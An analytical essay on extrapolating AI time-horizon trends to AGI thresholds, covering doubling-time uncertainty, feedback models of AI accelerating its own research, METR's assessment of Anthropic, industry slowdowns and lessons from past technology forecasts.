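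METR's own measurements leave d, the percentage by which each doubling time is shorter than the last, just as uncertain. The horizon doubled every 222 days on average between GPT-2 and the first GPT-4, and every 151 days between that model and Opus 4.5. If the change was gradual, d is about 6%. On METR's earlier task suite, where GPT-4's horizon was 5.4 minutes instead of 3.5, the same three models give about 2.5%. Fourteen more doublings would take 39 months with the first value and 48 with the second. Most of that nine-month difference comes from the change of less than two minutes in GPT-4's measured horizon.

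The uneven scale that Nguyen and Fithian describe could also bend the trend on tasks longer than any METR has tested, and fitting more curves to the existing data can't show whether it does.

The good fit shows that the doubling time has been fairly stable. Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon grew nearly ten-thousandfold, while estimates of the doubling time for different parts of that period mostly stayed between three and eight months. This makes an exponential a reasonable forecast for the next few doublings.

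The exponential is also a fair default for longer forecasts, if it is treated as an assumption. An accelerating curve needs a value for the acceleration parameter d, and a levelling curve needs a ceiling. The data supply neither, so a forecaster who uses these curves needs an outside argument, such as one about how much AI will speed up its own development or how long companies can keep buying more computing power. Without such an argument, the exponential requires the fewest assumptions. It also lies between the other two curves, although that doesn't make it the most likely of the three.

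Alexander offers a rough way to judge how long the default should last. For a trend whose causes are a complete mystery, Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's Law, the rule that a trend will typically last about as long again as it already has. The chance that a trend of age a survives another s years is then

a / (a + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old. At that age, the rule gives a 22% chance that the trend changes within two years and a 60% chance that it lasts the 56 months that 14 doublings would take. But if the relevant trend is the faster one that began in 2024, it is only two years old, and its chance of lasting 56 months is 30%. The rule also doesn't predict whether growth will speed up or slow down when the trend breaks.

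Extrapolating to a one-month threshold assumes that the doubling time will hold for three or four more doublings. Extrapolating to a 125-year threshold assumes that it will hold for about 14, nearly as many as METR has measured since GPT-2.

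## What could change the growth rate before the threshold is reached

Fitting curves to past data can't show whether the doubling time will stay the same, so a forecaster has to look at what produces the growth. The constant r combines the yearly gains from more computing power, more researchers, better training methods and, increasingly, help from AI itself. It could fall if companies run short of money or chips or choose to slow down, and it could rise if AI speeds up its own development. The best recent evidence suggests a rise, but it comes from one company, which withheld most of it from the public.

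### How long the inputs can keep growing

Suppose capability rises as a fixed power, a, of the computing power that developers use for training. The growth rate is then

r = a·g + m

where g is the growth rate of computing power and m is the progress that comes from better methods. To keep r constant, developers need exponentially more computing power. They also need a steady flow of new methods, which they have sustained by hiring more researchers and running more experiments.

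Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power behind the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. It thought this could continue until 2030, with electricity and chip production as the tightest limits. At that rate, computing power grows about 1,000-fold every five years. To keep up, a company that spends $1 billion on a training run today would have to spend about $1 trillion in five years, less whatever it saves from cheaper chips.

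Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, argued in *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025) that money, electricity, chips and research staff would all become hard to scale up around the end of the decade. By then, he thought, either AI would be doing much of the research or progress would slow. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, expects a slowdown sooner, from about 2027. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at problems. Companies started with so little of this training that they could increase it many times over without raising their total spending much. Once it takes up a large share of the budget, Ord argues, it can grow only as fast as the budget does.

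Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts revenue growth at the leading AI companies at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of eightfold in 2026, and companies can spend that revenue on chips. In its study of Anthropic, METR saw no sign that computing power, training data or a lack of new ideas would hold the company back over the next 12 months. According to Infobae, METR changed its mind about these limits several times during the study and isn't confident in the conclusion. The study's 12-month outlook is also too short to say much about 2030.

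A slowdown would delay the threshold more if it started earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that growth in computing power accounts for half of the time horizon's growth rate, and that it slows from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year. Each later doubling of the horizon would then take about 55% longer. The table shows the resulting delays, starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026.

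| Slowdown begins | Doubling time before it | Delay to a one-month horizon | Delay to a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 4 months | 2 months | 25 months |
| January 2027 | 7 months | 9 months | 49 months |
| January 2030 | 4 months | none | 6 months |
| January 2030 | 7 months | none | 29 months |

A slowdown in 2030 comes too late to affect the one-month threshold at either rate. If horizons double every four months, it barely affects the 125-year threshold either, because horizons will have doubled nearly 12 of the required 14 times by then. Limits on inputs are therefore a much stronger objection to forecasts that assume slow growth or a very high threshold.

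### When AI speeds up its own development

If better AI makes AI research go faster, the growth rate rises with capability. A standard way to write this, with A for capability, is

dA/dt = cA^(1+e)

Dividing both sides by A gives a proportional growth rate of cA^e, so each doubling of capability A multiplies the growth rate by 2^e. Growth is exponential when e is zero. When e is negative, AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

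To solve the equation, put all the terms in A on one side and integrate. If r0 is the growth rate today, the result is

A(t) = A0 / (1 − e·r0·t)^(1/e)

For any e above zero, the bracket shrinks to nothing and A becomes infinite at

t = 1 / (e·r0)

With a doubling time of four months today, capability reaches infinity after about ten years if the feedback parameter e is 0.05, three years if e is 0.15 and one year if e is 0.5. Even weak positive feedback eventually has this result, so the argument over whether there will be an explosion is about whether e is positive and stays positive.

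That depends on two opposing effects. Better AI does more of the research, but the easiest improvements run out first. Suppose that doubling capability multiplies research effort by 2^λ, while the remaining improvements become harder to find by a factor of 2^β. Then

e = λ − β

and growth accelerates only if λ is larger. While people still do most of the important work, or experiments have to wait for chips, λ will be small. It could rise as AI takes over more of the work, and it could fall again if chips become the bottleneck, so a value of e estimated today may not last. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote a July 2026 note for METR on whether this kind of feedback could sustain itself.

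Real AI systems can't become infinitely capable, and Ord gives one reason the curve must break before that point. The equation assumes each improvement immediately helps produce the next, but developers need time to train a new model, test it and put it to work. If each round of improvement takes at least four months and yields at most two doublings, capability can't double faster than every two months, and the explosion becomes exponential growth at a faster rate than before.

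This rules out an infinite horizon at a finite date, but it may not delay a finite threshold by much. If e = 0.15 and the doubling time is four months today, the horizon grows from 12 hours to 125 years in 30 months without a limit and in 35 months with the two-month limit. At a constant growth rate, it would take 57 months. Ord's objection is strongest if rounds are slow or each one achieves little, since the limit then takes effect early.

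### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure this feedback. METR estimates that Anthropic is now progressing about twice as fast as before, or somewhere between 1.3 and 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

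The main published evidence is the 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but its size depends on the method. METR's alternative analyses gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

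A faster rate doesn't prove feedback, because something other than AI could have caused it. Reasoning models, for instance, seem to have raised the growth rate in 2024, and they could have been a one-off improvement in training methods. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the new acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

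Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with an earlier model a few months before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Todd doubts such figures too, since an earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

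People also still do the most important work in AI development. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the key stages of training on its own. This limits how much AI speeds up its own development today, but the effect could grow if AI learns to do that work.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages, according to thezvi. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish called the material commercially sensitive and said it could show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that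 removing it makes METR's work harder to check. The motive is reasonable, but the removal means a forecaster who uses the factor of two is relying mostly on METR's judgement.

Anthropic's own earlier statements were more cautious. In an August report, it said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, 2026). The private version of that report was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's September report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and its report on Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. METR's 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because it includes newer, unreleased models.

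The two organisations disagree less than "twice as fast" and "not yet twice as fast" suggest. Anthropic's August statement compares the pace of its research with what the pace would be without AI, while METR compares recent progress with past progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is also less than double.

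The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic crosses it when progress is, or soon will be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

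### What the study implies for a date

METR's numbers give a rough value of e under some strong assumptions. Suppose horizons doubled every 130 days before the speed-up and now double 1.9 times as fast, every 68 days, or 5.3 times a year. If feedback raised the growth rate 1.7-fold over a year's doublings, e is about 0.14, and the curve reaches infinity in a little under two years. Replacing 1.7 with METR's lower figure of 1.3 gives about four and a half years, and the upper figure of 3 gives about one.

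Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, which is near the early end of that range. But one year of faster progress isn't enough to show whether it compounds. If AI tools instead gave Anthropic a single large boost in 2026, e could be zero from here on. AI capability would then follow a steeper exponential, which doesn't become infinite on any finite date.

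The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters set the 125-year threshold, took the study as strong evidence for early dates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) already favoured uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, over time horizons. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1, estimate how fast the remainder doubles and extend the trend to the level an Automated Coder would need. This is still a first-order exponential, but with a different measure. In August their forecast dates had barely moved.

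Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts a lot in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also puts the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

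They checked the new date with several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Their existing model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in how much each point on the Epoch index adds to uplift | July or December 2027 |
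| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI automates | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

Most of these methods don't include further speed-up from automation, yet they still give dates of 2027 or 2028. The forecast therefore depends less on that speed-up than on the recent growth rate being real and lasting another year or so.

The rows' agreement is weaker support than it looks, because they share much of the same evidence from Anthropic. The February date is the least convincing. The original model gave a very low probability to a 1.7-fold speed-up, so the runs that match it come from the edge of the model's range and could match for the wrong reasons. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. Lifland and colleagues looked for why the model was wrong but reached no firm conclusion.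 They also say they published quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt any would change the overall picture.

The best evidence against a faster growth rate is still the slow growth that Naam found on real research tasks at OpenAI. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR warns that its index may exaggerate real improvement. Both estimates could be right if AI is improving quickly at work that a computer can check and slowly at everything else. In that case, a forecaster could use METR's faster rate for a benchmark threshold but should be wary of using it for AGI.

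### Deliberate slowdowns

Everything so far assumes that companies develop AI as fast as they can. The forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 is explicitly conditional on nobody substantially slowing development on purpose, and the forecasters want companies to slow it substantially.

The effect of a temporary change in speed is easy to calculate. If AI progresses at m times the old rate for a period P, then returns to the old rate without having reached the threshold, the crossing comes earlier by

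(m − 1) × P

A year at 1.9 times the old rate brings the crossing forward by 10.8 months. Two years at half speed delay it by one year. A full pause (m = 0) delays it by its own length. A one-year pause after that year of fast progress would therefore leave AI about five weeks behind the old trend.

A pause in AI development delays the threshold date by the length of the pause, even when AI speeds up its own development, as long as the growth rate depends only on capability. Capability and the growth rate then both resume where they stopped. In practice, some inputs continue during a pause. If companies keep building data centres and researchers keep having ideas, progress will be faster afterwards and the delay will be shorter than the pause.

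The pauses of 2026 were too limited to affect the date much. OpenAI stopped one type of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in August, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Even if it had stopped all its work, AGI would have come at most two weeks later, and no later if a rival was going to get there first. In September it paused training of its most capable models again, with no end date, saying it would resume once confident in additional safeguards. By late November it had released two new models, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

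A slowdown across the industry would matter more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for one on 12 September so that safety work could catch up. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump did not. Support in principle may not be enough. In June, Anthropic said it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, since otherwise a halt would only change who was ahead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* said this obviously would not happen.

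Companies would also need to agree on what to measure. OpenAI has proposed measuring perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text, after the first stage of training. An agreement on perplexity would limit that stage directly, but it might not slow the growth of time horizons much if companies could still improve models through reinforcement learning. A forecaster would then have to estimate how much r had fallen.

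The growth formula doesn't include the probability of a slowdown, so a forecaster has to estimate that separately. Suppose the chance of AGI by some date is 60% at full speed and 15% if the industry slows down, and the chance of a slowdown is one in three. The overall chance is then 45%. Someone who quotes the 60% figure as a prediction has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that every attempt to slow AI down will fail.

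## Turning uncertain inputs into a range of dates

A forecaster who accepts constant exponential growth still has to choose a baseline, a doubling time and a threshold. Defensible choices give dates for reaching the threshold that range from January 2027 to February 2034. If the forecaster gives each input a probability distribution instead of a single value, the result is a range with a stated chance of containing the date, though that chance is only as reliable as the distributions.

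### Nine dates from one baseline

The table starts from a 50% time horizon of 16 hours in mid-March 2026, roughly the level of Claude Mythos Preview. The doubling times are METR's estimates from data since 2024, since 2023 and since 2019. Months and years are working time, as before.

| Threshold | Doublings needed | 89 days each | 131 days each | 207 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 3.4 | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
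| One year | 7.0 | November 2027 | September 2028 | February 2030 |
| 125 years | 13.9 | August 2029 | March 2031 | February 2034 |

Choosing 207 days over 89 delays a one-month horizon by 13 months but a 125-year horizon by four and a half years.

The baseline matters less. METR's interval for Mythos runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. At 131 days per doubling, starting from the bottom of that interval moves all the dates in the middle column four months later, and starting from the top moves them nearly eight months earlier.

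A grid like this shows a disagreement well, but it doesn't show how likely each date is. The earliest and latest dates each require both an extreme threshold and an extreme doubling time, so they are less likely than the dates in the middle.

### From a grid to a probability distribution

A simple way to add probabilities is to assume that the number of doublings, n, and the doubling time, T, are both lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow the normal bell curve. A lognormal quantity is always positive, and it is as likely to be twice its median or more as half its median or less. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

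ln(wait) = ln n + ln T

The sum of two independent normal quantities is also normal, so the wait is lognormal too. Its median is the product of the two medians, and the variance of its logarithm is the sum of the two variances.

Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that AGI is between 3.4 and 13.9 doublings away, and 80% sure that the doubling time is between 89 and 193 days, with equal chances of being above or below each range. The medians are then 6.9 doublings and 131 days, which multiply to 901 days. An 80% range covers 2.56 standard deviations of a normal distribution, so the standard deviations of the two logarithms are

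ln(13.9/3.4) / 2.56 = 0.55 and ln(193/89) / 2.56 = 0.30

The standard deviation for the wait is √(0.55² + 0.30²), or 0.63. The 80% range therefore runs from 13 to 66 months, which is the median divided and multiplied by 2.23. The median date is around the end of August 2028, and the 80% range is April 2027 to September 2031.

These input ranges are illustrative. No measurement shows a 10% chance that AGI needs a horizon longer than 125 years, and 193 days is the upper limit that puts the median doubling time at 131 days. The doubling-time range is deliberately wider than a statistical fit would give. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months, which spans a factor of 1.4, while the 80% range assumed here spans a factor of 2.2. The fitted interval covers uncertainty about the past growth rate, assuming growth was exponential, but not the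 chance that the rate will be different over the next five years.

A common shortcut is to multiply the two low ends together and the two high ends together, which would give January 2027 to July 2033. But that is a 92% range, because the two inputs are unlikely to both be extreme in the same direction.

The next table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
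|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs uncertain and independent | April 2027 | August 2028 | September 2031 |
| Doubling time known to be 131 days | June 2027 | August 2028 | March 2031 |
| Threshold known to be 6.9 doublings away | November 2027 | August 2028 | October 2029 |
| Logarithms of the inputs have a correlation of 0.5 | February 2027 | August 2028 | August 2032 |
| One-in-four chance that the trend never gets there | June 2027 | June 2029 | no such date |

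Learning the doubling time exactly would shorten the 80% range from 4.4 years to 3.8, while agreeing on the threshold would shorten it to two years. With these inputs, uncertainty about the threshold accounts for about three quarters of the variance in the logarithm of the wait. More testing of AI systems would mostly improve the estimate of the growth rate, so it would narrow the range less than agreeing on the threshold would.

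Assuming that the inputs are independent is convenient but probably wrong. Someone who thinks benchmarks exaggerate progress on real work has a reason to choose both a higher threshold and a slower growth rate. Both choices push the date later, so this kind of correlation widens the range but leaves the median the same. The inputs could also offset each other. Daniel Kokotajlo's comments on his own model suggest that a forecaster who expects growth to speed up may also require a longer horizon, which would narrow the range.

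The last row makes the biggest difference. Equal weights on the four curves in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* would give a 25% chance of never crossing the threshold, because the curve with a ceiling almost never crosses it. The median moves ten months later, and the 80% range, which runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, loses its upper end because the chance of ever crossing is only 75%. Equal weights may well overstate the chance of a ceiling, but any chance of a permanent stall above 10% would still leave the range without an upper end.

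### Why the late side is longer

In the first row of that table, the early end of the range is 16 months before the median and the late end is three years after it. The average date is March 2029, more than six months after the median. The dates skew late because the calculation divides by the growth rate, so a drop in growth lengthens the wait more than an equal rise shortens it.

Suppose the doubling time is equally likely to be 89 or 207 days. These correspond to 4.1 and 1.8 doublings a year, which average 2.9, or one doubling every 124 days. But the average of the two doubling times is 148 days. For a threshold 13.9 doublings away, averaging the growth rates and then calculating the wait gives an answer about 11 months shorter than calculating both waits and averaging them. By Jensen's inequality, the mean of 1/r is greater than 1 divided by the mean of r whenever the growth rate r is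 positive and uncertain.

The skew can be extreme if the growth rate might be close to zero. The wait is longer than t whenever r is smaller than ln(C*/C0)/t. If the probability density of r at zero is some positive number p, then for long waits

chance of waiting longer than t ≈ p × ln(C*/C0) / t

When the probability of waiting longer than t falls only as 1/t, the mean wait is infinite, even if the growth rate r is certain to be positive and the threshold is therefore certain to be crossed.

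For example, suppose the growth rate is equally likely to be anything between zero and four doublings a year, and the threshold is 6.9 doublings away. The median wait is 3.4 years. The chance of waiting more than ten years is 17%, and the chance of waiting more than 100 years is 1.7%. If the forecaster counts every wait longer than ten years as ten, the average is 4.7 years. Raising the cap to 100 years gives 8.7, and raising it to 1,000 gives 12.7. Each further tenfold increase adds another four years, so the average grows without limit as the cap rises.

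The lognormal example has a finite mean only because a lognormal distribution gives almost no probability to growth rates near zero. In that example, the chance of waiting more than ten years is 1.3%, and the chance of waiting more than 100 years is about two in a billion. Nobody has grounds for that much confidence that AI progress won't stall. The lognormal is reasonable for the middle of the distribution, but the forecaster has to judge the chance of a stall separately, as in the last row of the table.

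A small chance of very slow growth can make the mean date infinite, so an infinite mean does not show that AGI is far away. The median is the better single date to quote because it hardly changes when the far tail does.

### The same tail in a feedback model

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this problem returns in another form if AI speeds up its own development, even though growth would then not stay slow. The paper starts from the feedback equation dA/dt = cA^(1+e) and replaces smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random times, more often as capability rises.

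In this model, capability is certain to become infinite if e is positive and never does otherwise, so randomness affects only the date. Without randomness, the date is 1/(e·r0) from now, so a small e delays it just as a small growth rate does in the exponential model. Li and colleagues prove that if e is uncertain and has positive probability density at zero, the chance of waiting longer than t falls as 1/t and the mean wait is infinite.

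They illustrate this with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months and a published estimate of λ/β, the ratio that compares the returns to research effort with the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The estimate's 90% interval runs from 0.727 to 2.094, and e is positive only if the ratio is above 1. A lognormal distribution fitted to that interval gives a 74% chance of an explosion. If one occurs, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7.4% chance of more than ten.

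The mean wait is still infinite with a lognormal distribution, because the wait becomes endless at a ratio of 1, which is well inside the plausible range. A model with feedback can therefore have an early median and a very long tail. Li and colleagues stress that these figures illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts of AI development.

Even if we know e exactly, the date depends on whether progress comes in small steps or large ones. The table uses e = 0.39, for which the smooth equation gives 16.7 months.

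| Size of each improvement | Mean wait | 90% range | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | almost zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 20% |

Random differences in timing average out over many small improvements, but if progress comes from a few large ones, the time to reach the threshold depends heavily on when the first arrives. Large steps make both very early and very late dates more likely, so a forecaster who expects progress to depend on a few breakthroughs should give a wider range in both directions. No one can directly measure the size of an improvement, which is one reason the model can't supply a real forecast.

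Waiting for more evidence may not help much either. In this model, uncertainty about the remaining wait is always proportional to the wait's expected length. For doubling-sized improvements, the standard deviation is 37% of the expected wait, whether that is 19 months or two months.

Li and colleagues also calculate how soon an observer could tell accelerating growth from steady growth, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. If improvements are 1% each, the observer needs 130 of them, which takes 6.6 months on average and leaves about ten months. If improvements are doublings, the observer needs nine, which takes 17.3 months and leaves less than two months. The test assumes that the observer sees every improvement, knows exactly when it happened, and knows both the starting rate and the size of the acceleration to look for. Forecasters who rely on a few dozen published models would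 find it much harder to tell the two kinds of growth apart.

One version of the model adds a fixed delay before each improvement starts helping with research. In this version, capability never becomes infinite, however short the delay. This supports Toby Ord's objection about the time between rounds of improvement. Growth is still faster than exponential.

### How wrong past trends have been

Ordinary exponential trends also have random ups and downs, and older technologies give some idea of how large these are. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested forecasts of the cost of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing and many industrial chemicals. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, which means that each year it changes by an average amount plus a random shock whose effect is permanent.

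A random walk forecast starts from the latest data point, so an unusually good year shifts the whole forecast. METR instead fits a straight line, and its forecast returns to that line after a good year. Farmer and Lafond found that random walk forecasts of costs were more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

The forecast error has two parts. Future shocks add up, and the forecaster has also misjudged the average rate, because past shocks distorted it. If the forecaster estimates the rate from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error in the logarithm of cost is

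K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the estimated size of a typical yearly shock. The first term, τ, comes from future shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the true rate. The second, τ²/m, comes from misjudging the rate. The two are equal when τ = m, so a forecaster with three years of data who looks more than three years ahead should worry more about the rate than about bad luck. The fraction in front allows for the fact that K is an estimate too.

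To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond started at each point in a technology's history and forecast every later year using only the previous five changes. This gave 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The squared errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. Shocks tend to persist, so one good year makes another more likely. With a correction for this, the formula matched the errors well over the whole 20 years.

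The match is a little less impressive than it sounds, because they chose the strength of the correction to fit the errors. Averaging the persistence they measured in the individual technologies gives a much weaker correction, which fits less well. They also used the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had, to exclude 13 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power. A forecaster who doesn't know in advance which trends will last should expect larger errors.

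Their example shows how wide the resulting ranges can be. The price of solar modules had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. From 33 years of data, they still estimated a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

When forecasters sometimes check one trend against another, both may be wrong in the same way. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on Wright's law, under which costs fall as cumulative production grows. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. If two AI trends depend on the same companies and spending, their agreement is likewise weak evidence that either will continue.

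### Random progress and the crossing date

Farmer and Lafond give the error in capability at a fixed date, while an AGI forecast needs the error in the date at a fixed capability. For a random walk with a known drift r and yearly shocks of size σ, the time of the first crossing follows a distribution called the inverse Gaussian. If L stands for ln(C*/C0), its density is

f(t) = L / (σ√(2πt³)) × exp(−(L − rt)² / (2σ²t))

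The mean wait is L/r, as in the simple formula. The standard deviation is σ√(L/r³), which grows only as the square root of the distance to the threshold.

Calculating this requires a value for σ. Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also had larger shocks. Extending that relationship to a time horizon that doubles every 131 days suggests yearly shocks of about 1.2 doublings. This is a rough guess because the horizon grows more than twice as fast as the fastest of those technologies improved, and because a different fit to the same data gives 2.1 doublings.

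With random shocks of 1.2 doublings, the standard deviation of the crossing date is about six months for a one-month horizon and 11 months for a 125-year horizon. A 20% error in the doubling time shifts those dates by three months and a year, respectively. The shocks therefore add more uncertainty than the doubling-time error at the nearer threshold, but slightly less at the distant one.

In the lognormal example, adding these shocks would raise the standard deviation of the wait only from 25 months to 27, because most of the uncertainty comes from the threshold and the growth rate. The random walk also allows capability to fall, but the best available AI system rarely gets worse, because developers can keep using an older system. A distribution that allows only upward steps would be more realistic, but it would need an estimate of how large the steps are.

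### METR's own interval

In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a range of dates for when AI would reach a one-month horizon. They considered several sources of error separately, including noise in the human times and the weight given to families of similar tasks. For each source, they randomly altered the data 10,000 times, refitting the trend each time and recording when it reached one month. Their central estimate was late 2029, with an 80% interval from late 2028 to early 2031. The current version gives a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031.

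The interval is a good estimate only of how much the date could move because METR measured the past imperfectly. It takes the one-month threshold as given and assumes that exponential growth continues at the measured rate. METR said at the time that most of its uncertainty came from factors the exercise left out, namely future changes in the trend and the gap between its tasks and real work. Horizons have since grown faster than the trend behind the interval.

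The paper considers models that allow for changes in the trend and notes that they often give very wide ranges. It says wide ranges may be appropriate for a long-term forecast, but it leaves the calculation out of scope and discusses the likely changes in words. That is fair for a paper about measurement, but the 80% interval is easy to quote without the paper's warning. A reader who sees only the interval will probably think METR was 80% confident that such a system would arrive within those dates, when METR's actual uncertainty was much greater.

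### What to report with the date

Anyone who publishes a date from this method should give enough detail for a reader to recalculate it: the measure, the success rate, the baseline and its date, the threshold in working hours, the doubling time and the years used to estimate it, and the assumed shape of the curve.

A range also needs a probability and a list of the errors it covers. If it covers only measurement error, the forecaster should say so in the same sentence as the dates. A forecaster who assumes that nobody will deliberately slow AI development, or that growth will never stall, should say how likely that assumption is to fail.

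Probabilities for particular years are often clearer than a range, because they can include the chance that the threshold is never reached. In the lognormal example, there is a 31% chance of crossing by the end of 2027 and an 86% chance by the end of 2030 if growth stays exponential. With a one-in-four chance that growth stalls for good before the threshold, these figures fall to 23% and 64%. Both pairs depend on a guess about stalling, since the first assumes that chance is zero.

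## How earlier dated extrapolations turned out

Since at least 1960, forecasters have predicted dates by extending growth curves to a threshold, and their dates have been both too early and too late. World population ended up far below a curve that had fitted two thousand years of data. Computers reached an early estimate of the brain's speed sooner than predicted, but human-level AI did not arrive at the same time. In the 2020s, AI has mostly improved faster than forecasters assumed, though more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project that assumed accelerating progress.

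The table gives the inputs of six forecasts. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil compared computers with the brain. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level AI.

| Forecast | Measure | Starting value | Assumed growth | Threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960 | World population | Just under 3 billion | Faster than exponential | Infinity | November 2026 |
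| Moravec, 1988 | Operations per second for $10 million | Supercomputers of the 1980s | Doubling every two years | 10 trillion | Before 2010 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Neural-network calculations per second for $2,000 | 2 billion in 1997 | Doubling every year | 20 million billion | 2020 |
| Cotra, 2020 | Training computation, adjusted for better methods | About 10^23 operations | Fast, then slowing | About 10^36 operations | About 2053 |
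| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 50% time horizon | About an hour | Doubling every seven months | 167 working hours | Late 2029 |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | 80% time horizon for coding | About 15 minutes | Ever shorter doubling times | Years of work | March 2027 |

### A curve that fitted for two thousand years

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They argued that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster instead of running into its limits. The curve that best fitted the estimates was

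N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t is the date in years. Population becomes infinite in mid-November 2026, and from any earlier date it doubles in about half the time left. This is the feedback equation for AI that speeds up its own development, with e close to 1, and Li and colleagues begin their paper on that subject with the 1960 forecast.

Von Foerster's "doomsday" paper gave its date an uncertainty of 5.5 years either way, and its subtitle made the date conditional on population growth continuing as it had for two millennia. The exact day, 13 November, was partly a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster never expected the catastrophe and thought people would find ways to keep the population in bounds.

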